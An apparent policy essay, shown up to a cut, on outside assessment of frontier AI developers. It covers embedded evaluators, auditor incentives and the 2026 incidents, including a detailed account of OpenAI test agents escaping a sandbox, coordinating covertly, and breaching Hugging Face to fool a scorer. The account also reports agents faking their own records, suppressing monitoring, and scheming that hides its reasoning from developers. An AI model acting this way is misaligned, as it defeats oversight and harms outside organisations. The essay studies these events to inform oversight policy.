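A company could refuse a request for information, but it would have to give the assessor a reason. It could remove sensitive details from a report before publication. The assessor would keep control of the text and tell readers if a removal affected the conclusions. The company would then publish a reply with a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepted, and would later report on its progress.

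Without the quarterly reports, continuous assessment might make a company safer, but the public would learn of a problem only if the company or the assessor chose to disclose it. Three months is a long time in AI development, so the reports are better suited to showing whether a company fixes its weaknesses than to warning of an emergency.

Developers have reason to hesitate over admitting outside assessors. An assessor may learn something that would help a competitor build a better model, and no contract can make her forget it. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before she could join a rival. Certain senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised.

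An assessment can also produce evidence for a lawsuit. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. If assessments stay voluntary, a developer that invites scrutiny may expose itself to lawsuits that a more secretive competitor avoids, which is a good argument for making assessments compulsory. Charnock and colleagues instead mention that contracts could let a developer withdraw before the findings are published, but a developer would be most tempted to do so when the findings were bad.

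### Looking inside the training run

An assessor with continuous access doesn't have to wait for a finished model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that waiting could be a mistake because of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

A finished model that schemes would escape detection only if it schemed when it was unlikely to be caught and testers couldn't understand its reasoning well enough to predict its behaviour outside the tests. Training could produce both conditions. Suppose that halfway through training, a model writes in its reasoning that it should please the grader so that nobody changes its goals. The developer notices and trains it on examples of more agreeable reasoning, and the finished model no longer writes such things. It may have stopped trying to protect its goals, or it may only have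 stopped writing about it. Tests of the finished model alone can't show which, but an assessor who had seen the earlier version would at least know to ask.

Apollo Research wants outside assessors to test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data and review the developer's record of how it responded to warning signs. The record matters because corrections that each seem sensible can be harmful together. For example, a developer that removes alarming reasoning every time it appears may end up selecting models whose reasoning only looks harmless. Assessors could do much of this work while training continues, so it need not delay a release.

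The argument has some gaps. Nobody has seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments, and Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. Apollo also intends to do these assessments itself, so it stands to benefit if they become standard. But developers could start by running an outsider's tests on their own checkpoints, which would reveal few secrets. The possible benefit seems large enough to justify trying that.

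### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, whether or not its competitors did the same. He wanted the evaluators to verify that a developer was following its stated safety practices. Altman also promised independent evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access". According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support, but short of a commitment.

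Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* followed the negotiations over what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. Three days later, one source thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

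The companies' fear of leaks is legitimate, since a fact about how a company trains its models can be both a trade secret and the best evidence that the training is unsafe. For the same reason, a company with the right to redact trade secrets can use it to hide unfavorable findings if nobody outside can challenge the redactions.

Anthropic announced its first partner, Faculty, on 18 September. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) left many details to be worked out. A fuller arrangement with METR followed on 15 October. Its aim, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

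Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted content. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on alignment.

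These terms are close to what Amodei promised, at least for METR. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and METR is alone in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the bottom tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. NDTV adds that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review. A cautious company might reasonably build trust this way, but the arrangement also gives SecureBio a reason not to annoy Anthropic in the meantime.

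Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell thinks Anthropic's comparison to resident bank examiners counts against the arrangement, and he has a point, since the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks were about three times that size. But METR can choose what to examine, and six people who choose well may find more than a larger team that examines what the company selects.

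### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a research lab, will judge the quality of the alignment tests OpenAI gives its models after training. Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

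Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, gives the fullest account of the terms. The terms differ in several ways from what Amodei and Altman had promised.

| | September pledges | OpenAI's November terms |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Amodei: whether the company follows its own safety practices | A separate, agreed subject for each assessor |
| Duration | Amodei: an ongoing arrangement | Four months for Apollo Research; six weeks for Transluce, with a further eight weeks intended in early 2027 |
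| Access to staff | Altman: like an employee's | Apollo Research may talk to pre-approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
| Publication | Amodei: key findings without editorial control; OpenAI: editorial independence | Two reports from Apollo Research; nothing public from Transluce about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | OpenAI: companies may protect sensitive information | OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

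Apollo Research's agreement has an unusual rule that it can publish what employees tell its assessors only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. The rule would apply, for example, if an engineer said that her team routinely ignored a certain alert. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo Research may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This gives OpenAI a good deal of control, but it also lets readers see when the company was unwilling to have a claim tested, which is the kind of clue Lippmann recommended.

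Critics said these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read the Slack messages in which OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams.

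OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers, all closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face breach. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, other employees may hesitate to speak frankly to an assessor.

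OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors. It told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to the tools and models most important for checking safety claims.

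Some outside assessors have deep access. METR can sample checkpoints from the training run, read records of the model's behaviour and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Six people from Apollo Research will each spend about four months inside OpenAI, or about 24 person-months in all. In a pilot there in July and August, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research each sent one researcher for about three weeks, or roughly six person-weeks in all. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings while the public received a broad summary, and that the researchers couldn't disclose OpenAI's redactions. Apollo Research can at least explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

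The scope is a bigger problem. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed work was less extensive. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. As thezvi points out, no assessor is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments, which Amodei had given as the main purpose of embedded evaluators. The four assessments may produce excellent evidence about particular models, but on Brundage and colleagues' scale their scope is closer to AAL-1 than to the company-wide view of AAL-2.

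METR has also tried reviewing several developers at once, in less depth than an embedded assessment. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a developer is releasing a model. Such reviews include models that customers have never used, and they let readers compare developers.

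### Audits and reviews required by law

These arrangements all depend on the developers' consent. Illinois's SB 315 removes some of that choice by requiring large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's main duties, which include publishing a safety framework. Charnock and colleagues list the law among existing regulatory requirements, alongside the EU's voluntary code of practice, which obliges its signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models.

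An Illinois auditor could think a developer's models were unsafe and still find that the developer had met every duty in the law. But a company can't drop the audit because last year's result was embarrassing, which gives the Illinois audit an advantage over even the best voluntary agreement.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with auditors. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state and give people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer whose model was certified would have had a defence in lawsuits over injury or damage the model caused. Companies would have had a strong incentive to seek certification, and to seek it from the least demanding certifier. The Attorney General could have withdrawn a certifier's status for being lax, but only after discovering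 the problem.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), pending in Congress, contains both audit provisions and limits on state laws. Depending on its final wording, it could extend audits nationwide or stop states from going further than a weak federal rule. The American AI Security Act, also pending, would add a review before release. Such a review can miss internal use, so it would work better alongside access during training than as a substitute for it.

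President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but the signatories left open how to carry it out. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

Even so, the accord may have had some influence. OpenAI cited it when announcing the four agreements less than two months later but, according to thezvi, did not mention Altman's more demanding pledge. OpenAI can plausibly claim to be keeping the vaguer promise on terms it negotiated itself.

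### Who pays the assessor, and whom the assessor can tell

Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluations, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so if a report frightened them, it could lose more money than the evaluation contract is worth.

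Payment can affect even an honest assessor's judgement. Suppose a developer pays an assessor $2 million a year and has a 90 per cent chance of renewing the contract each year. Ignoring interest, the contract is worth an average of $20 million (2 ÷ 0.1). If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 50 per cent, it costs the assessor $8 million on average (0.4 × 20), or four years' fees. The assessor's reputation for honesty would have to be worth at least that much to offset the loss.

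The best evidence on this problem comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared this system with one in which auditors were assigned to plants at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system reported far more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

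The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money. It is also harder for a second assessor to check an alignment finding than for a second technician to check a smoke measurement. But frontier developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the assessors. Random assignment might be impractical with so few qualified assessors, but even a short approved list would stop a company from choosing whoever it expected to be most lenient.

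Refusing developers' money only partly protects an assessor's independence. METR has in the past declined payment from developers for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to see anything. After OpenAI commented on a draft of METR and Redwood Research's report on their investigation of the Hugging Face breach, the two groups changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. To their credit, they also acknowledged, as Reuters reports, that they had been thinking about the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Their account shows how a company can influence a report without asking for any finding to be removed.

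Goodfire is in an even more awkward position. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its work, and thezvi cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company whose findings go mainly to a developer that might one day buy it is closer to a contractor than to an auditor.

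A developer may not need to dismiss an assessor it dislikes, because a six-week contract soon ends anyway. American securities rules make it harder to drop a financial auditor quietly. A listed company must announce a change of auditor within four business days and describe certain recent disagreements, and the former auditor must state whether it agrees with that description. A similar rule for AI would cost little and leave companies free to change assessors, but it would alert the public when they dismissed one.

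The terms made public so far mostly cover what assessors can publish, not whether they can go to the authorities. Charnock and colleagues would turn to the government only as a last resort, and think its role should be developed as the practice matures. Going to the company first is sensible for most problems, since the company can usually fix them fastest. It is risky if the senior employee or the board is the problem, or if the danger is too urgent to wait for several rounds of meetings.

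An assessor's confidentiality agreement can't override a subpoena, but officials have to know enough to issue one. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but it doesn't clearly protect an outside assessor's staff. Financial auditors have firmer rules. If an American auditor reports to a company's board that management has failed to deal with a serious illegal act, the board has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it doesn't, the auditor must send the report to the Commission. An AI assessor would need a similar duty, a named agency to receive the report, and a definition of which dangers are serious enough to report.

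## Would an alarm sound in time? The incidents of 2026

An assessor's duty to report a danger helps only if somebody has noticed it. Until this year, arguments about whether anyone would notice in time relied mostly on comparisons with aircraft, banks and government agencies. In 2026, AI agents from several developers got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. For some of these incidents, there are now enough dates to work out who knew what and when.

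### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent is given software with a known weakness and must exploit it. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to see the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox with no direct connection to the internet, though they could fetch software packages through an internal service.

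Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, so its agents rarely gave up and instead looked for ways to cheat.

On 8 July the agents reached the open internet through a flaw in the package service. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone also used the service as an improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face to look for material about the test. Between 11 and 13 July they used login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, to run code on 41 servers and copy four private code repositories.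 They went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, explains that the company detected it largely with its own AI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days later. By the time of its disclosure, Hugging Face had also gone to law enforcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes, but it did not know who the attacker was.

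OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. It discovered its part in the attack only because its agents had meanwhile been breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 secrets on the company's internal systems, including credentials for one of its security monitoring tools. On 19 July a security alert led staff to investigate, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

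By OpenAI's account, nine days passed between the start of the attack and the call that identified the attacker, though Tom's Hardware counts ten. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had heard about it.

The incident was close to an ideal case for what McCubbins and Schwartz call fire-alarm oversight. The victim, Hugging Face, saw the harm, had every reason to complain, and did so within days. But its complaint did not name the company responsible, and identifying that company took some luck. Hugging Face might eventually have done so without help, since its investigators had come across the name of one of OpenAI's servers. A smaller company without its own security team might never have noticed the intruder.

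### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs three times before the attack. On 26 May, 46 days before it, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, six days before the attack, responders investigating a crash of the package service found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut it down, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again a day later.

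On all three dates, someone at OpenAI had noticed something but failed to see how serious it was. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July what the agents' messages meant. It accepts in hindsight that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

This is good evidence that the company had information about the danger well before outsiders could have seen any harm, but weaker evidence that an outside overseer would have prevented the attack. In a weekly report, the events of 5 July might have looked like a success, since staff had found a serious flaw, fixed it and told the vendor. The overseer would have needed to ask why the agents had been trying to get out and whether they would try again.

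OpenAI offers its customers a tool in which a second model reviews an agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that this tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested. The company had not been using the tool on the hacking test. An outsider could have discovered that gap by asking once, in any month of the year, which of OpenAI's safeguards applied to its internal tests.

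The training records also contained evidence. OpenAI later searched the research model's written reasoning and found that serious unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, had risen sharply during one training run. Nobody had looked for it at the time, but Apollo Research's proposal for outside assessment during training would give someone a reason to do so.

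### What the outside review could see

The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended, which is far less time than the NTSB usually takes.

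OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded what individual agents had done and the reasoning they had written down. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. This access allowed them to correct part of the public account. OpenAI (2026) had first said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not included any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and stopped.

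OpenAI originally planned to give the reviewers only two days, and the first set of transcripts contained about 285 that its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back, and on the third visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. As a result, the reviewers revised and greatly expanded their report. But they had no right to return, and a company that disliked the first draft could have held them to the two days.

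OpenAI also decided what the review would cover. It agreed to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. That left out the warning in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The reviewers did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of the company's own investigation. They also did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had developed in training, or whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances.

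Within those limits, they were unsure about several things.

- **Missing records.** They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that had written them, and estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board.
- **Altered records.** In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked small parts of the record of their own actions. The reviewers found no sign of large-scale tampering. They could not rule it out, because the agents went on to gain more control over OpenAI's systems before the company copied the message board on 20 July.
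- **The main model.** OpenAI had locked the research model away after the attack, so the reviewers could not run it to see how often it would behave in the same way again.
- **Their own assistants.** Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process), far more than three people could read. The reviewers had to hand most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have.

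Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt's later remark that the AI agents' findings were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". This would affect a continuous supervisor as much as a team that arrives after an incident. The supervisor would have more time but also more material to read, and would probably need the same unreliable help from AI agents.

### How long it took to find out

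The Hugging Face attack is the best documented of the year's incidents. For several others, it is unclear when the developer found out.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When outsiders learned | Lag from event to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: breaches of three organisations | From April | Apparently Anthropic, looking back | Unclear | Public: 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
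| Google: breach during testing | May | Unclear | Unclear | Public: September, when Google confirmed a press report | 93 to 152 days |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Apparently OpenAI, looking back | Unclear | Australian government: 10 September | 84 days |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Law enforcement: by 16 July; public: 16 July, with OpenAI named on 21 July | 5 days to the first disclosure, 10 to the name |
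| OpenAI: agent contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring | Within minutes | Public: by 25 September | At most 5 days |

The ranges for Anthropic and Google allow for any date within the month. Meta also belongs on the list. Axios reported in August that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, both Anthropic and Meta had announced that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

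The two short lags are easy to explain. Hugging Face caught the intruder itself, and by September OpenAI was watching its agents much more closely. In the other three cases the lag was about three months or longer, and the victims do not seem to have raised the alarm. Agents from the same developer entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal within a month, but the Australian government, with far greater resources than Hugging Face, learned about its incident 12 weeks later.

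These lags include the time a developer takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to tell anyone, either of which may be weeks. Better monitoring would help with the first delay, and a legal deadline would help with the second. For the Anthropic, Google and Medicare cases, the available dates do not show how much of the lag came from each delay.

California's allegations about the September incident point to a third delay, between detecting a problem and stopping it. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, but that nothing stopped the training run automatically and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. That is long enough to matter, because in July agents needed less than 13 hours to spread through much of Hugging Face's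 infrastructure, although two hours would have been a short delay for a bank examiner.

The table is also biased towards incidents that people found fairly quickly. An incident from May that nobody has yet discovered would have a lag of more than six months, but it cannot appear in the table. The true average lag is therefore longer than the average for known cases, though nobody can say by how much.

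### One alarm and many searches

Supporters of incident-triggered review can find considerable encouragement in these events. Before 16 July, the public knew about almost none of the incidents. Hugging Face's disclosure prompted a series of searches. OpenAI searched its records and announced on 28 July that agents had used other people's exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services during the same attack, and a few more during other tests. Anthropic's disclosure came two days later. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI and outside researchers have since found further cases in which agents used websites, or communicated with each other online, in ways the company had not intended.

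A single alarm therefore led several companies to look for the same kind of problem. A patrol in June might have examined chatbots' medical advice instead. McCubbins and Schwartz saw this focus as an advantage of fire alarms.

The same searches are also the best evidence against relying on alarms, because they found breaches that were weeks or months old and had set off no public alarm. If Hugging Face had been slightly worse at detecting intruders, the public might have gone on believing that frontier models did not do such things outside experiments. Google's breach happened in May, but in late July KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures. It warned that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not prove they had had none.

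A defender of alarms could reply that the undetected breaches did little damage, and that the alarm sounded when the damage was serious. OpenAI gave this some support in July, when it reported that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. But how much harm the agents did was not determined by how closely anyone was watching, and the smaller breaches were a useful warning of the larger one. If Anthropic or Google had published an account of its earlier breach in May, OpenAI's responders might have read their own alerts of 27 June and 5 July differently. NASA's system for reporting aviation near misses exists to share such warnings, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

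The record therefore partly supports both sides. The alarm directed attention very effectively once it sounded, but it sounded late and depended on an unusually capable victim.

### Whether anyone filed a statutory report

The public does not know whether any developer filed a statutory incident report about any of these cases. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face attack. That could mean a formal report under California's SB 53, a phone call to the FBI or something in between. California keeps these reports confidential, so one could exist without the public being able to find out.

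KQED interprets the law as not requiring a report. The clause on deception leaves this open to argument, but OpenAI would have had at least a reasonable case for not reporting. European law might not have required a report either. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU's definition of a serious incident is based mainly on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses.

A broader definition would not have been enough without a shorter deadline. If SB 53 had treated the loss of administrator-level control that OpenAI found on 5 July as a reportable near miss, its 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Under the 72-hour deadline that New York will apply from January, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack began. Even then, an official would have had to read it promptly, understand it and ask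 OpenAI why it had already restarted the tests.

For the older incidents, when the reporting deadline starts matters more than how long it is. Reporting laws usually count from discovery, so a company that does not search its own records may never have to report an incident. A duty to search, perhaps after any developer announces a new kind of failure, would have revealed the Anthropic, Google and Medicare incidents more reliably than a shorter deadline.

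### The figure of 80 incidents

The most quoted number in this debate comes from California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Bonta's complaint says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had published accounts of 27 such incidents by the time he sued, or about a third of the total at most.

CBS News quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but the others may not be comparable to it. IBTimes UK stresses that these are cases OpenAI reported about itself, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has tested the claim. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) repeats the complaint's wording that OpenAI lost control of its agents, which covers more than escapes or attacks. An agent that briefly reached a website it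 should not have visited and a group of agents that took over another company's servers could each count as one loss of control.

It is also hard to say what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, because a recurring failure could count once or many times. Bonta treats the July attack, which involved about 700 agents, as a single incident. By about the time of the attack, METR had documented 44 incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's list includes agents that faked results or acted against their users' wishes, so its total cannot be added to California's or compared with it.

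The number is still informative because OpenAI has no obvious motive to exaggerate its own failures to a prosecutor, so the figure is more likely to be too low than too high for whatever OpenAI was counting. NPR notes that it is also larger than anything outside researchers had found. Outsiders learned of most of these incidents only because a state official with subpoena power asked, and he asked because of Hugging Face. A supervisor with a right to see the company's incident log could have kept a running count from the start.

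### How long repeated checks take to find a fault

Supporters of monitoring often assume that more frequent checks will find problems sooner. A simple model shows when this is true. Suppose a fault appears at a random moment and persists until someone finds it. An overseer checks at regular intervals of length *T*, and each check has a chance *d* of catching the fault, whatever happened at the previous ones. On average the first check comes *T*/2 after the fault appears. It takes 1/*d* checks on average to catch the fault, so after the first check there are another 1/*d* − 1 intervals to wait. The expected delay is

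*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2).

A thorough audit every six months that catches half of all faults would take an average of 6 × (2 − 0.5) = 9 months to find one. A superficial weekly check that catches only one fault in ten would take an average of 1 × (10 − 0.5) = 9.5 weeks. Each weekly check is one-fifth as likely as an audit to catch the fault, but weekly checking finds it about four times sooner. Even if each weekly check caught only one fault in 40, it would take about as long as the audit to find one.

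These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *d* for a frontier developer, but they can be applied roughly to OpenAI's case. Its agents started using message boards around 13 May and, apart from a short break in July, continued until the attack on 11 July. Eight weekly checks fit into that period. If each had a one-in-ten chance of catching the practice, there would have been a 57 per cent chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.9⁸). A six-monthly audit would have had about a one-in-three chance of falling within those 59 days, and half that chance, about 16 per cent, of catching anything.

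Catching a fault, however, requires understanding it. OpenAI's staff saw the message boards in May and again in June and did not stop the agents using them. If outside checkers had shared the staff's assumptions, *d* would have been close to zero however often they looked.

The model fails completely when every check has the same blind spot. Suppose that 30 of every 100 faults occur in a part of the company that the checks do not cover. Weekly checks will find the other 70 after an average of 9.5 weeks, and daily checks with the same success rate will take 9.5 days. Neither will ever find the 30, however often the checks are run. The gap that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring was a blind spot of this kind. OpenAI had a worse one, because the agents that could suppress its monitoring alerts could also disable the monitoring itself, according to the Associated Press. A supervisor who relied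 on a feed from that software would have seen a week with no sign of trouble.

The best remedy for a shared blind spot is a different kind of check. People often notice what software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Hugging Face's security team saw what OpenAI did not because it was a different kind of check from anything inside OpenAI. A sensible overseer would probably assign the deep inspections to people who had not designed the routine reports, and would still want victims and employees to have somewhere to complain.

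The assumption that faults persist also matters, because a weakness in a sandbox may last for months, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted only about two and a half days. A weekly check would probably have missed the attack while it was in progress. Frequent outside checks are better at finding the conditions that make an attack possible than at interrupting one.

### When the first event cannot be undone

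Hugging Face could recover from most of what happened to it. Its staff replaced the stolen credentials and cut off the agents' access. OpenAI could rebuild its own systems and shut down the research model, though this took longer than expected. The company believed on 23 July that it had stopped everything running on that family of models, then found and shut down another version on 29 July. OpenAI could shut the model down because it still had the model. If somebody had copied the weights to a computer outside the company, deleting every version OpenAI held would not have affected that copy.

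An alarm may be of little use after a dangerous model's weights have been stolen. The thief can keep using the model, copy it or remove its safeguards, and penalizing the developer later will not recover it. The same would be true after the release of a dangerous pathogen designed with a model's help, or after an attack on a power grid that killed hospital patients before engineers restored power. If an agent permanently escaped human control, there might be no chance to review what happened.

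One of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Nobody can check this prediction yet, but there are reasons to hope it is too pessimistic. Serious accidents in other industries often follow smaller failures with the same causes, and the attack followed three warnings inside OpenAI and at least two breaches at other companies. A permanent escape or a theft of weights might also have precursors, such as agents probing the storage where a developer keeps its models.

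But such precursors would be near misses with no victim outside the company. Hugging Face could report an intruder on its own servers, but not an agent that had tried and failed to copy OpenAI's weights. Only the developer, or someone with access to its records, could see that attempt. For harms that cannot be undone, a warning is useful only if it comes at the failed attempt, and an outside overseer who waits for a victim to complain will miss it.

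## Does public attention last long enough to change what companies do?

Public reporting of an incident is of little use unless somebody responds and keeps working on the problem after news coverage fades. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, and two members of Congress introduced a bill two days later. Passing a law usually takes much longer, and checking that companies obey it takes even longer. If voters and legislators lose interest before then, a developer can make promises and wait for the uproar to end.

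### The issue-attention cycle

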